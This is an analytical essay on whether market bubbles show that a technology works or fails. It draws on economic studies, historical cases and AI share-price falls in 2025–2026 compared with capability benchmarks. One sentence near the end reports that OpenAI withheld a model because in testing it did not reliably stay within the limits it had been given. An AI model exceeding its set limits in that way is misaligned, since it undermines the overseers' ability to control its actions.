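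Economists such as Shiller, who explain bubbles by contagious enthusiasm, have other reasons to doubt that investors priced new technologies rationally. During the dot-com boom, many investors relied on the false claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Thaler's example of the CUBA fund is stronger evidence that markets can get a price wrong, because uncertainty about future technology can't explain its 70% premium. The fund was small, though, and such a mistake is much harder to prove for a whole industry. Pástor and Veronesi argue only that a boom and a crash are not enough to show that investors were foolish.

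Gutierrez and Ready object that in the model's simpler version, the economy gets only one chance to adopt the technology, on a date set in advance. If that date is near and the technology falls just short of the hurdle for adoption, a little good news can change the outlook from no adoption to immediate adoption. All the systematic risk then arrives at once, and share prices drop.

Real businesses can adopt a technology whenever they like, so the same good news might bring the expected date of adoption forward by a year or so, increasing risk only slightly. Gutierrez and Ready reran the model with a flexible adoption date, using Pástor and Veronesi's code, and found that share prices rose steadily until adoption. They tried 16 combinations of the model's main settings, and all of them produced a bubble when the date was fixed but none did when it was flexible. They could produce a bubble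 with a flexible date only by choosing settings they consider implausible.

Pástor and Veronesi had also studied flexible adoption and reported that their conclusions still held. But for that case they showed only the ratio of share prices to invested capital, which rises and falls. That ratio can fall while prices rise if the companies' capital grows fast enough. For example, a company with $100 million of capital and a ratio of 4 is worth $400 million. If its capital grows to $150 million and the ratio drops to 3, it is worth $450 million, and its shareholders have made money.

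If dot-com shares fell because the technology was succeeding, they should have fallen while the companies' profits were still improving. That pattern would distinguish this explanation from others, but it is also missing from the dot-com crash. Gutierrez and Ready found that among the fifth of Nasdaq companies with the highest prices relative to sales, both actual profits and analysts' forecasts for the coming year, measured against shareholders' capital, fell along with share prices. Pástor and Veronesi themselves wrote in 2006 that Nasdaq companies suffered an "unprecedented decline" in profitability in 2000 and 2001. One-year profits are only a rough guide to investors' long-run expectations, but they moved in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts.

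Gutierrez and Ready then examined companies held by five investment funds that specialise in AI. Between October 2022 and December 2025, the companies' share prices and profits rose together. A survey they cite found that about 70% of firms were actively using AI, so large-scale adoption should already have seemed likely enough to push prices down. They conclude that if an AI bubble bursts, the growing likelihood of adoption probably won't be the cause. Their figures end before the fall in share prices in autumn 2026. That fall would support Pástor and Veronesi's explanation only if investors still expected AI companies' profits to grow and had become more worried about how far the whole economy depended on AI.

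### Goldfarb and Kirsch's four conditions

In their 2019 book, Goldfarb and Kirsch identify four conditions that make some new technologies more likely than others to attract bubbles.

The first reason is that a technology may work without anyone knowing who will pay for it or which companies will make money. In the early 1920s, radio could already carry a voice across a city, but it was unclear how a company would make money from broadcasts that people could hear for free. Investors could believe almost any forecast because there was so little evidence to contradict it.

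For a bubble to form, investors also need a way to bet on the technology. Shares in a pure-play company, whose fortunes rest on a single technology, are a direct bet on that technology. In 1999, eToys was a pure-play bet on online shopping, while most of the value of Toys "R" Us came from ordinary shops. When a large, varied company develops a new technology, even great excitement about it can have only a small effect on the company's share price.

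Novice investors make a bubble more likely because they have little experience of judging prices and may not realise how much the experts disagree. A compelling story also makes a bubble more likely because it gives many people the same optimistic belief at the same time. Charles Lindbergh's solo flight across the Atlantic in 1927 did this for aviation. It was easy to understand and made a future of air travel seem close, but it was not evidence about the profits of any particular aircraft maker.

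These conditions reinforce one another. Uncertainty makes the story possible, the story attracts novices, and a pure-play company gives them a way to act on it. But novices often arrive because prices are already rising, so their presence may be a symptom of a bubble as well as a cause. It is also easy to find a compelling story after a boom, because people remember the stories told during it. The conditions are therefore more useful as a checklist for a current technology than as proof of what caused a past bubble.

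AI clearly meets the condition of uncertainty. There is direct evidence about what the systems can do, but much less about which companies will keep the profits, how far competition will cut prices, and how long today's chips will remain useful. In Benartzi and Puntoni's earlier example, reasonable people can value the same AI company at $62 or at $8.

The story about AI is at least as strong as the one about aviation. People who expect AI to do most office work within a few years can treat almost any current price as low, and nobody can prove them wrong until those years have passed. Investors can also try AI themselves, which they couldn't do with Lindbergh's flight. That makes the story more persuasive, though using a chatbot doesn't show them the profit margin of the company that runs it.

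Companies focused solely on AI, known as pure plays, were scarce at first. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta pay for much of the AI boom, but their shares are only a partial bet on AI because they also earn money from advertising, shopping and software. OpenAI and Anthropic are much closer to pure plays, but ordinary savers could not buy their shares while they remained private. Stock-market listings remove that barrier. Daily Maverick regards the recent wave of listings and share sales as perhaps the clearest sign of a peak, because it lets insiders sell to outsiders. The companies could instead be raising money to cover the enormous cost of data centres.

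The evidence on novice investors is the weakest. Anyone with a brokerage account can buy one of the specialised AI funds that Gutierrez and Ready studied, and many people who never chose to bet on AI own shares in the big technology companies through their pensions. Neither fact shows that inexperienced buyers are setting the prices. An analyst would need to know who bought AI shares near the peak and how much they paid. Large companies have also financed much of the building from their own revenue and by issuing bonds, and experienced executives can make serious mistakes too.

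So AI clearly meets two of the conditions, increasingly meets a third, and may meet the fourth. Goldfarb and Kirsch's reasoning implies that a bubble is more likely around AI than around a technology that meets none of them.

### Which explanations also allow for failure

The explanations differ on whether bubbles also form around technologies that don't work.

Carlota Perez's theory covers technologies that became part of a revolution, so it largely leaves open whether a bubble shows that a technology works. Speculators in her installation periods back many ideas that fail, but she doesn't calculate what proportion succeed. Her website quotes a May 2026 article by the writer Lü Peng, who reads her theory as a warning that the collapse of a bubble can be the end for a technology that never becomes viable. On that reading, a crash can be the start of a golden age only if the technology already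 works well enough, which someone would have to establish separately.

The growth uncertainty explanation applies easily to technologies that fail. Suppose a company is developing a machine that has a 10% chance of working. The company will be worth $1 billion if the machine works and nothing if it doesn't. A fair price today is about $100 million, yet nine times out of ten the investors will lose everything. The shares are expensive because success, though unlikely, would be so valuable.

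Pástor and Veronesi's adoption model is the exception, because its boom and fall occur in the cases where the technology succeeds. If most bubbles formed this way, a crash would be evidence that the technology worked. But Gutierrez and Ready's results give little reason to think that many do, so the model is a poor reason to take comfort from a crash.

Goldfarb and Kirsch's conditions most readily allow for bubbles around technologies that fail, because none of them requires the technology to work. A company can sell shares in a machine that nobody has built, and novice investors can believe an exciting story about it. Uncertainty may even be greatest before anyone has a working model, since there are no test results yet to contradict the story.

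## How often does a bubble surround a technology that fails?

Goldfarb and Kirsch's conditions allow a bubble to form around a technology that doesn't work, but they don't specify how often this happens. Anyone who treats a bubble as evidence that a technology will fail needs to know that frequency. Researchers have counted bubbles around important innovations, but nobody has made a comparable count for technologies that failed.

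### Fifty-one major innovations

*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles*, a 2018 paper by Alina and Sorin Sorescu of Texas A&M University and two colleagues, covers 51 major innovations that reached the market between 1825 and 2000. The researchers found bubbles in the share prices of companies that sold the innovations in 37 cases (73%). They define a bubble as a rapid rise in price followed by a decline, so the 37 may include cases that Goldfarb and Kirsch would call only a boom and bust.

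In *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018), a press release from INFORMS, the journal's publisher, Alina Sorescu says that earlier research mostly identified bubbles in hindsight, whereas her team used statistical tests. *Two Centuries of Epochal Innovation and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the project, tracked share prices and dividends.

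Tests that use prices and dividends usually look for growth that feeds on itself. The overpriced part of a share has to grow at the rate of return investors want, which is faster than dividends normally grow. The ratio of price to dividends, *y*, then moves further and further from its usual level. A simple test fits this equation to the data:

next month's *y* = *a* + *b* × this month's *y* + random noise

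Over ten months, a gap of 10 between the ratio and its usual level shrinks to about 6 if *b* is 0.95 and grows to about 16 if *b* is 1.05. A value of *b* clearly above 1, followed by a fall, suggests a bubble. But repeated good news about a company's growth can produce the same pattern, so the test is better at finding booms than at proving that investors were foolish.

The bubbles were larger when the innovation was more radical, when the public knew more about it at its launch, and when other products could make it more useful, as apps do for a smartphone. Companies typically sold new shares during the bubble, and sold more in larger bubbles.

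Most surprisingly, shares in the innovating companies beat the market on average from the start of the bubble to its end. Suppose a company's shares rise from $100 to $300 and fall back to $150, while the market gains 20%. Someone who held the shares throughout made 50%, 30 percentage points more than the market, but someone who bought at $300 lost half their money. Sorescu and colleagues take the positive returns as a sign that the innovations added value to the companies and the economy despite the bubbles.

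That conclusion is probably right for these 51 innovations, but an innovation gets onto a list of major ones largely by succeeding. The 2014 version was even more selective, with only 16 innovations that the researchers considered "epochal". A company that sold something historians now regard as major was likely to do well over a long period anyway. The study fills in only one row of the table that a reader would need:

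| | Bubble | No bubble |
|---|---|---|
| Major innovations, 1825–2000 | 37 | 14 |
| Technologies that failed | Not counted | Not counted |

All 37 bubbles surrounded important innovations because the researchers looked only at important innovations. The study shows that bubbles are normal around major successes, but it can't show that a bubble makes success more likely.

### Important technologies without a bubble

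Goldfarb and Kirsch set out to avoid a different selection error. They imagine someone who studies only racehorses that won the American Triple Crown, finds that most ate more grain than vegetables, and concludes that grain makes horses fast, even though the losers may have eaten the same food. To learn what causes bubbles, researchers also have to study technologies that never had one.

Goldfarb and Kirsch built their sample in two stages, so descriptions of it differ. They developed their theory from 58 innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970, then tested it on 30 later ones, including the internet, liquid crystal displays and keyhole surgery. The publisher advertises the combined total of 88 technologies. In their introduction, Goldfarb and Kirsch report only that some of the innovations had speculative bubbles and others didn't, without giving a percentage to compare with the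 73%.

Goldfarb and Kirsch's individual cases are more informative. They found a boom and bust in radio and weaker ones in television and the telephone. Telephone shares rose from $145 in October 1881 to $296 in March 1883, fell to $150 by the summer of 1884, and later recovered to between $200 and $230. Goldfarb and Kirsch found no speculation around insulin, even though it transformed the treatment of sick children. They also found no boom and bust in the laser or polyester, nor any event or story that might have drawn investors in.

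Electric arc lighting had a bubble in London but not in Cleveland, Ohio. In April 1879 the inventor Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland with twelve arc lamps. Wealthy local people who knew Brush or his associates financed his company, and they rarely traded their shares. In London the public could buy shares in companies with rights to the same system. Stock-exchange customers settled their trades only once a fortnight, so they could bet on shares they couldn't afford. British electrical companies that registered in the first five months of 1882 had permission to raise £9 million. In mid-May the value of the main Brush company in Britain fell by £600,000 in three days.

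Arc lamps worked equally well in both cities, but the cities differed in how easily inexperienced people could buy and sell the shares. The London crash was therefore evidence about the rules of the London Stock Exchange rather than about arc lighting.

Goldfarb and Kirsch took their 58 innovations from economists' writing on long waves, which focuses on technologies that seemed important to the whole economy. Their list probably leaves out most failures too, though it includes at least one disappointment, the Wankel rotary engine, which few carmakers apart from Mazda sold for long.

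People also tend to remember the booms that crashed. PBS's *With market bubbles, what goes up doesn't always come down* summarises a study by William Goetzmann, who examined 42 national stock markets from 1900 to 2014. When a market had at least doubled in three years, a crash wiped out the gain only 10% of the time. Greenwood and colleagues found a much higher chance of a crash, roughly even, for booming industries, partly because a whole market spreads risk across many industries. Goetzmann's test is also stricter, since a market that has doubled must fall by half to lose its gain. He warns against drawing conclusions from a handful of famous bubbles.

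### Excitement without a share price

Many technologies fail without a bubble. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. The news went around the world, but other laboratories couldn't reliably reproduce the result. The state of Utah put about $5 million into a research institute that closed in 1991, but the public had no cold fusion company to buy shares in.

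The United States also spent about $1 billion between 1946 and 1961 trying to build aircraft that ran on nuclear power. One bomber carried a working reactor on test flights, but the reactor never powered the engines. Taxpayers provided the money, and most of the work went to large contractors such as General Electric, whose share prices depended on many other products. President Kennedy cancelled the programme without causing a market crash.

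Private investment hides other failures. Issues in Science and Technology's *What's Behind Technological Hype?* blames start-ups' huge losses on extreme hype and investors who believed it, and says start-ups now stay private for twice as long as they did during the dot-com boom. If a technology fails while the start-ups developing it are still private, a study of stock-market prices will not record a bubble.

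Theranos, a blood-testing company, is the clearest case here of a soaring valuation around a technology that didn't work. It claimed that its machines could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood. Investors put in more than $700 million and valued the company at about $9 billion in 2014. The machines couldn't do what Theranos claimed, and the company closed in 2018. But Theranos was only one company, it never sold shares on a stock exchange, and ordinary blood tests continued to work.

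### Booms around technologies that disappointed

Shares in 3D Systems, an American maker of 3D printers, rose from less than $10 at the beginning of 2012 to about $97 in January 2014. Enthusiasts expected people to make household goods on printers at home instead of buying them. By the end of 2015 the shares were below $10 again, and the company had stopped making its $999 home printer.

Over the same period, 3D Systems' yearly revenue rose from $230 million in 2011 to $666 million in 2015, though much of the growth came from buying other companies. Dentists, hearing-aid makers and aircraft manufacturers were already using 3D printing successfully. The forecast about homes failed, but only partly, because hobbyists later bought large numbers of cheap printers from Chinese companies such as Creality and Bambu Lab. A researcher who labelled 3D printing a failure in 2015 might label it differently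 today.

The metaverse, a set of shared virtual worlds in which people were supposed to work and socialise, has been a greater disappointment. Facebook changed its name to Meta in October 2021 to show its commitment to the idea. The cryptocurrency of Decentraland, a virtual world that sold plots of digital land, was about as close as the public could get to betting on the metaverse alone. Its price rose from roughly 75 cents just before the name change to nearly $6 a month later. By the end of 2022 it was about 30 cents, although most cryptocurrencies had also fallen heavily by then.

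Meta reported that its virtual- and augmented-reality division lost about $58 billion from 2021 to 2024, on revenue of about $8.5 billion. In October 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that Horizon Worlds, the company's main virtual world, had fewer than 200,000 monthly users, against a goal of 500,000. Meta's shares fell by about three-quarters between September 2021 and November 2022, then passed their old peak in early 2024 while the division was still losing billions. Meta earned nearly all its money from advertising, so its share price was a poor measure of the metaverse's success.

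Virtual-reality headsets work, in that they show a convincing three-dimensional scene, but most people didn't want to spend their days in one. 3D printing and the metaverse probably both failed, at least at the time of their crashes, if failure means falling far short of what investors hoped for, but neither did if it means that the systems can't do the task. Doctorow uses another standard, which is whether anything useful remains after the bubble. He thinks cryptocurrency left little of value behind, whereas WorldCom's fibre remained useful. The choice of standard can greatly change how many bubbles appear to surround failures.

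### The AI boom of the 1980s

AI has already been through a commercial boom and collapse. In the 1980s businesses bought expert systems, programs that applied hundreds or thousands of rules taken from interviews with specialists. A medical program might contain a rule that a patient with certain symptoms and test results is likely to have a particular infection. Unlike today's language models, these programs didn't learn from large amounts of data.

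The best-known commercial system, XCON, went into use in 1980 at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, where it checked customers' orders and worked out which parts each machine needed. Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* estimates that it was saving the company $40 million a year by 1986. According to the same book, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

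Expert systems were expensive to maintain. By 1987 XCON had about 6,200 rules, and roughly half of them changed every year as the company's products changed. Many expert systems also failed badly on cases their authors hadn't foreseen, because they had no general knowledge to apply. They could do some narrow jobs well but couldn't become the general advisers their promoters had described.

A related business sold Lisp machines, computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language that most American AI researchers used. One could cost around $100,000. Sales collapsed in about 1987, mainly because ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun had become fast enough to run Lisp at a much lower price. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt that year, and its larger rival Symbolics followed in 1993. Lisp machines still worked, so the collapse in sales is weak evidence about whether AI worked.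 The network companies had a similar problem when their fibre lost value because better equipment made capacity cheap.

Research funding shrank at about the same time. In 1987 Jack Schwartz took charge of the computing office at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, and cut its spending on AI. He doubted that expert systems would lead to anything more general, a judgement about the technology that he could have made without looking at any company's sales. The cuts made the commercial slump worse, because laboratories with DARPA money had been some of the best customers for Lisp machines. The slump damaged AI's reputation, and some researchers began to call their work something else.

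So the market collapse and the research cuts reinforced each other, and the limits of expert systems contributed to both. But research cuts can also happen without a market collapse. In 1973, when there was no AI industry, the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report on AI for a British research council, after which funding in Britain fell sharply.

Symbolics and a few other AI companies sold shares to the public, but the collapse is better documented in lost sales and bankruptcies than in share prices. It would also be hard to classify in a table of bubbles, because in 1987 expert systems had been oversold but AI still had a future. Other researchers were already working on neural networks, the approach behind today's language models. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential paper on how to train neural networks, and by the 1990s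 banks were using them to read handwritten cheques.

### What a bubble does to even odds

The Sorescus' 73% supplies one of the two rates needed to update even odds that a technology works. Out of 100 working technologies, 73 have bubbles. If 30 out of 100 failing ones do too, the chance that a technology with a bubble works is 73/103, or 71%. In general, if *q* is the share of failing technologies that have bubbles:

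chance that it works, given a bubble = 0.73 / (0.73 + *q*)

| Share of failing technologies with a bubble | Chance that the technology works, given a bubble |
|---|---|
| 10% | 88% |
| 30% | 71% |
| 73% | 50% |
| 90% | 45% |
| 100% | 42% |

A bubble can be fairly good evidence that a technology works or slight evidence that it doesn't, depending on how often failing technologies have bubbles, which nobody has measured. Even if they all did, a bubble would lower a 50% chance that the technology works only to 42%. A bubble can't be strong evidence of failure as long as most working technologies have bubbles too.

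However, the 73% applies only to major innovations. Bubbles were larger around the more radical ones, so they may well be rarer around technologies that work but never become important. If 20% of all working technologies had bubbles and 60% of failing ones did, the chance would fall to 25%. A critic could argue this way that a bubble suggests failure, but would need evidence for both percentages.

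The answer depends on which failures are counted. Most failed inventions never attract a public investor, so *q* would be close to zero if all of them were included. It would be much higher if the count covered only failures that attracted billions of dollars and constant press coverage. Those failures are a better comparison for AI, but the list of working technologies would then need the same restriction. Bubbles might be very common in both groups, in which case a bubble around AI would be almost no evidence of whether it works.

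Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, told Tech Brew in *What history tells us about an AI bubble* (2025) that bubbles aren't inevitable around every new technology, but seem more so around those the public regards as "transformative" from the start. People apply that word before they know whether the technology will succeed, so it can attract investors to failures as easily as to successes.

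A researcher could estimate the missing rate from lists of technologies that people made before they knew the outcomes, such as the charts of much-discussed new technologies that the consultancy Gartner has published yearly since 1995. The researcher would have to decide in advance what counts as failure and how many years to wait, then check whether shares in companies that depended on each technology boomed and crashed. This method would still be hard to apply to private companies, which have no public share price, and to large companies, whose share prices reflect many products.

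The missing rate, how often failing technologies have bubbles, matters much less to people who have tested a technology, because they don't start from even odds. If test results justify a 90% chance that the technology works, a bubble lowers that chance to 88% if 90% of failing technologies have bubbles, and raises it to 96% if 30% do.

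## Do AI share prices move with what AI systems can do?

Share prices might provide evidence about AI capability beyond test results, because investors risk their own money and have good reason to notice early if AI systems stop improving. If prices track capability, sharp falls in AI shares should tend to come with disappointing technical news. AI caused sharp falls in share prices in January 2025, early 2026 and autumn 2026. In the first two cases, news that AI had become cheaper or more useful set off the selling.

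### A cheaper model in January 2025

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that works through a problem in steps before answering. On several tests of mathematics and programming it roughly matched o1, a model that OpenAI had released in full the month before. DeepSeek had said the computing for the final training run of R1's underlying model cost about $5.6 million. That figure left out earlier experiments and salaries, but it was still far below what investors thought a leading model would need.

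On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost about $590 billion in value, more than any company had ever lost in a day. Investors worried that developers who could build good models with fewer chips would buy fewer chips. Apple's shares rose about 3% that day, and shares in Salesforce, which sells business software, rose about 4%. Both companies wanted to put AI into their products and stood to gain if it became cheaper.

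Cheaper AI can hurt or help a chipmaker, depending on how much more of it customers use. If each AI task needs a tenth as many chips, chip sales halve when customers run five times as many tasks and double when they run twenty times as many. Nvidia's shares had set a new record by late June, so investors either expected demand to grow enough to offset the drop in chips per task or had other reasons to buy.

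### Software companies in early 2026

On 30 January 2026 Anthropic released plug-ins for Claude Cowork, a version of Claude that carries out office tasks on a user's computer. One reviewed contracts and did other routine legal work. On 3 February shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal databases, fell about 16%, and shares in LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, fell about 20%. Investors then sold shares in software companies generally, and the software companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost roughly $830 billion in market value in about a week. Investors feared that customers would have AI do work they had been paying these companies for.

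The plug-ins were a small technical step, consisting mostly of written instructions and connections to other programs for a model that already existed. The size of the fall is therefore a poor measure of the size of the advance. Investors may also have misjudged the threat. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued at the time that AI systems would use existing software rather than replace it. But the selling makes sense only if investors thought AI tools were good enough to compete with that software, or soon would be, so it was not a sign that AI was failing.

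### How far AI shares fell in autumn 2026

The Nasdaq Composite and Nvidia both reached record highs on 6 October 2026. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reports that by 20 November Nvidia had fallen 47.5%, the Nasdaq 17.9% and the S&P 500 11.6%. More than half of the Nasdaq's decline came in the final week of that period, when it fell 10%, its worst week since March 2020.

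Many investors had hoped that Anthropic's stock-market listing would restore confidence. The company sold shares at $83 each, and trading began on 19 November. Its price then moved as follows:

| Date | Anthropic's share price |
|---|---|
| 19 November | High of $115.10, close of $97.17 |
| 20 November | Close of $88.91 |
| 25 November | Low of $73.85 |
| 1 December | Close of $110.76 |
| 3 December | High of $123.20, close of $121.04 |

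The shares gained 64% between their low on 25 November and the close on 3 December. Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 10%, extend winning run to 6th day* gives the first closing price and the December high, and UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut* gives the last closing price.

The rest of the market recovered more slowly. By 1 December the S&P 500 was 5.3% below its record and Nvidia was about 34% below its own, according to *Nvidia and other AI stocks recover more of their losses*, from the Singapore broadcaster CNA.

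### The reported causes

Debt was the most persistent worry. CBS News' *Tech stocks tumble as AI debt fears rattle Wall Street* (2026) blamed it for a fall in tech stocks in mid-October. In early November, *What's fueling Wall Street's growing concerns about AI?* (Compton, 2026) listed it alongside heavy spending, limited electricity supplies and political uncertainty. Higher interest rates made the debt more expensive. The Federal Reserve had raised rates in September for the first time in over three years (NHPR, *The AI boom had a really bad week*, 2026).

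Investors also sold AI shares after the midterm elections, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress and promised tougher regulation of AI, and voters backed local limits on data centres. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the selling to those votes. On 25 November, CNA (2026) named two further causes: proposed American tariffs on imports from 14 trading partners and rising inflation.

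Huang resigned from Nvidia in November amid a personal scandal, and on 20 November Reuters reported that the US financial regulator was examining the company's accounting. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November. Nvidia's shares rose 30% that day (Deutscher, 2026, *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*), although the speed of its chips had not changed since the previous trading day.

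Investors may have sold Alphabet shares because AI was working well enough to hurt the company's advertising business. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 12% on 29 October after it reported quarterly results. Christopher Low, an analyst at FHN Financial, said that search advertising had weakened and that investors worried this was partly because AI-assisted search was better at avoiding adverts (AFP, in TechCentral.ie's *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending*). He also called the returns on Alphabet's AI investments "not very good".

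The closest thing to a doubt about capability was a general worry about returns. CNA attributes the two-month fall mainly to fears that AI won't produce enough profit and productivity to justify the investment, and productivity depends partly on capability. The Los Angeles Times' *AI stock selloffs fuel fears Big Tech's best quarters are over* (2026) adds that companies had yet to prove they had enough customers. But none of these reports blames a new model that fell short, a failed test or slower technical progress. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, goes further and calls the fall a verdict on how AI is financed.

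That is fairly good evidence, but not proof. Journalists and analysts usually work out the reasons for a fall afterwards, and nobody knows what most sellers were thinking. Some may have tried the products and been disappointed, so it is worth checking whether the technology gave them a reason to sell.

### What the tests showed over the same period

The table sets capability measures beside the three market falls. The time horizons are METR's, at a 50% success rate.

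| Period | Market fall | ECI of a leading model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to February 2025 | Nvidia and other chipmakers | 142.3 (o1) | 60 minutes (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| August 2025 | – | 150 (GPT-5) | 214 minutes (GPT-5) |
| February to March 2026 | Software companies | – | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6), at least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| September to November 2026 | AI shares in general | 166 (GPT-6 Astra) | About a work week (GPT-6 Astra) |

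The ECI rose by about 24 points in the 21 months between o1 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading public model. That is 13 to 14 points a year, and the pace has been slightly faster since GPT-5. Epoch revises the index, so a model's score can differ by about a point between editions.

A single score also hides differences between kinds of work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Astra two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind it on software engineering. The software that connects a model to a test can change the result too. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, Astra scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features and 62.7% with neutral software, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

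METR's time horizons have become harder to measure as the best systems come closer to completing every task in its collection. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* described the collection as having over a hundred software tasks and called results above 16 hours unreliable. When METR (2026) revised the collection in January, it had measured how long people took on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. A correction in March lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The 2025 figures in the table predate that correction.

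The ECI scores stop in September, before shares peaked, so they can't rule out a technical disappointment in October or November. METR published newer results on 20 November, the day the Nasdaq fell 5.3%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used longer and more open-ended tasks than before. Astra's horizon of about a work week comes from this update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a report in The Information that the task length the best systems can handle has been doubling about every 3.6 months. Because METR changed the tasks, the jump from 16 hours to a week is not a precise measure of progress.

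The same update found that AI systems were clearly weak at judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on mathematics or programming by checking its answers automatically, but judgement is much harder to check. This could reasonably have disappointed investors who had expected AI to replace researchers soon, but AI shares had already been falling for more than six weeks. The finding also concerns how good the systems are at judgement, not whether they had stopped improving.

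METR also spent August to October inside Anthropic, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November, in the middle of the sell-off. The report concluded that Anthropic's models, including some it had not released, were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the conclusion.

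Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks METR's charts badly exaggerate what AI can do at work. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites internal OpenAI data showing that success on real research tasks improved much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that AI agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This is far short of completing half of the tasks that would take a person a work week, partly because real tasks often have vaguer goals.

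Naam's objection is a strong reason to doubt the level of METR's figures, but a weaker reason to think that progress stopped. OpenAI estimates that the success rate on those tasks was 23% in March, so it doubled in seven months. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI is reporting on its own systems, but the figures are unflattering enough to be fairly credible.

Public releases can also slow while progress continues. In late September, news emerged that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for safety reasons. In OpenAI's tests, the model didn't reliably stay within the limits it had been given. AI shares were still rising, so the crash didn't cause the decision. The decision also doesn't show that OpenAI had run out of ways to make its models more capable. But someone who tracked only the models on sale would have seen no advance.

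### Why one price can't separate investors' beliefs

Even a fall that investors agreed on could reflect many different beliefs. Suppose a company will earn $10 a share next year, its profits grow by 5% a year, and it pays them all out to shareholders. If investors want a return of 10% a year, each share is worth 10/(0.10 − 0.05), or $200. Any of the changes below would lower the price by about 47%, roughly as much as Nvidia fell.

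| What investors come to believe | Profit next year | Growth | Return wanted | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | $10 | 5% | 10% | $200 |
| Competition will cut profit margins | $5.25 | 5% | 10% | $105 |
| AI will improve more slowly, so profits will too | $10 | 0.5% | 10% | $105 |
| Money is scarcer, or the shares are riskier | $10 | 5% | 14.5% | $105 |
| Competition is tougher and money is scarcer | $8 | 5% | 12.6% | $105 |

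Only one of these rows involves doubts about capability. Someone who saw the price fall from $200 to $105 couldn't tell which row explains the drop, because one number can't determine three unknowns.

The effect can also go in either direction. If a company's rival releases a better model, investors may expect AI to do more for the whole economy but the company to earn less. Its shares would then fall because AI had improved, much as Thomson Reuters' did.

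Prices also respond to how progress compares with what investors expected. If investors expect a new model to add $10 billion to a developer's yearly profit and it adds $6 billion, the shares will probably fall, even though the model is better than the last one and makes more money. For the same reason, a share price can stay flat through years of rapid progress if investors expected that progress from the start.

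Some price changes may have little to do with beliefs about the company. When a company goes public, its employees and early investors usually have to wait to sell their shares. Mint reports that up to 315 million Anthropic shares became available on the first day of trading, which may have contributed to the fall, and that up to 303 million more would follow on 15 December. Funds that copy the Nasdaq-100 index, however, would have to buy Anthropic shares if the company joined it, so investors who expected it to join had a reason to buy first, whatever they thought of Claude.

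### What several prices can show together

Comparing share prices can rule out some explanations for a fall. When Nvidia's shares fell in January 2025, Apple's and Salesforce's rose. A general loss of faith in AI should have hurt all three, so a fear specific to chip sales is a better explanation.

A similar split appeared on 14 September 2026, when investors were considering a possible slowdown in AI development. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Nvidia fell more than 3% while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Nvidia needs other companies to keep spending on AI, whereas the other three could save money if everyone slowed down. An observer might therefore have drawn opposite conclusions about investors' confidence in AI from Nvidia's share price and from Meta's.

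On 20 November, by contrast, almost everything fell. The National (2026) reports that gold lost more than 4% amid signals that the Federal Reserve might raise interest rates again, and that Bitcoin reached its lowest price in over two years. Gold's price doesn't depend on whether language models work, so expensive borrowing probably explains part of the day's losses. Mathieu Racheter of the Swiss bank Julius Baer said that expensive financing limits how much investors will pay for each dollar of profit, even when profits are strong.

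Profits and valuations support him. About a third of the way through the autumn earnings season, the profits of S&P 500 companies were growing by roughly 26% a year, yet on 1 December the index traded at about 17 times expected profits. That was its lowest ratio since 2023, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). So investors were paying less for each dollar of profit, and not because profits had collapsed. They may still have expected the growth to end soon, for any of the reasons in the table.

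Unlike a shareholder, a bondholder receives no more than the promised payments, however good AI becomes, so the price of a risky bond depends heavily on the chance of default. On 25 November, bonds issued by CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, yielded almost 18%. Lenders clearly feared that the company might not repay them, which could happen even if every chip in its data centres were doing useful work.

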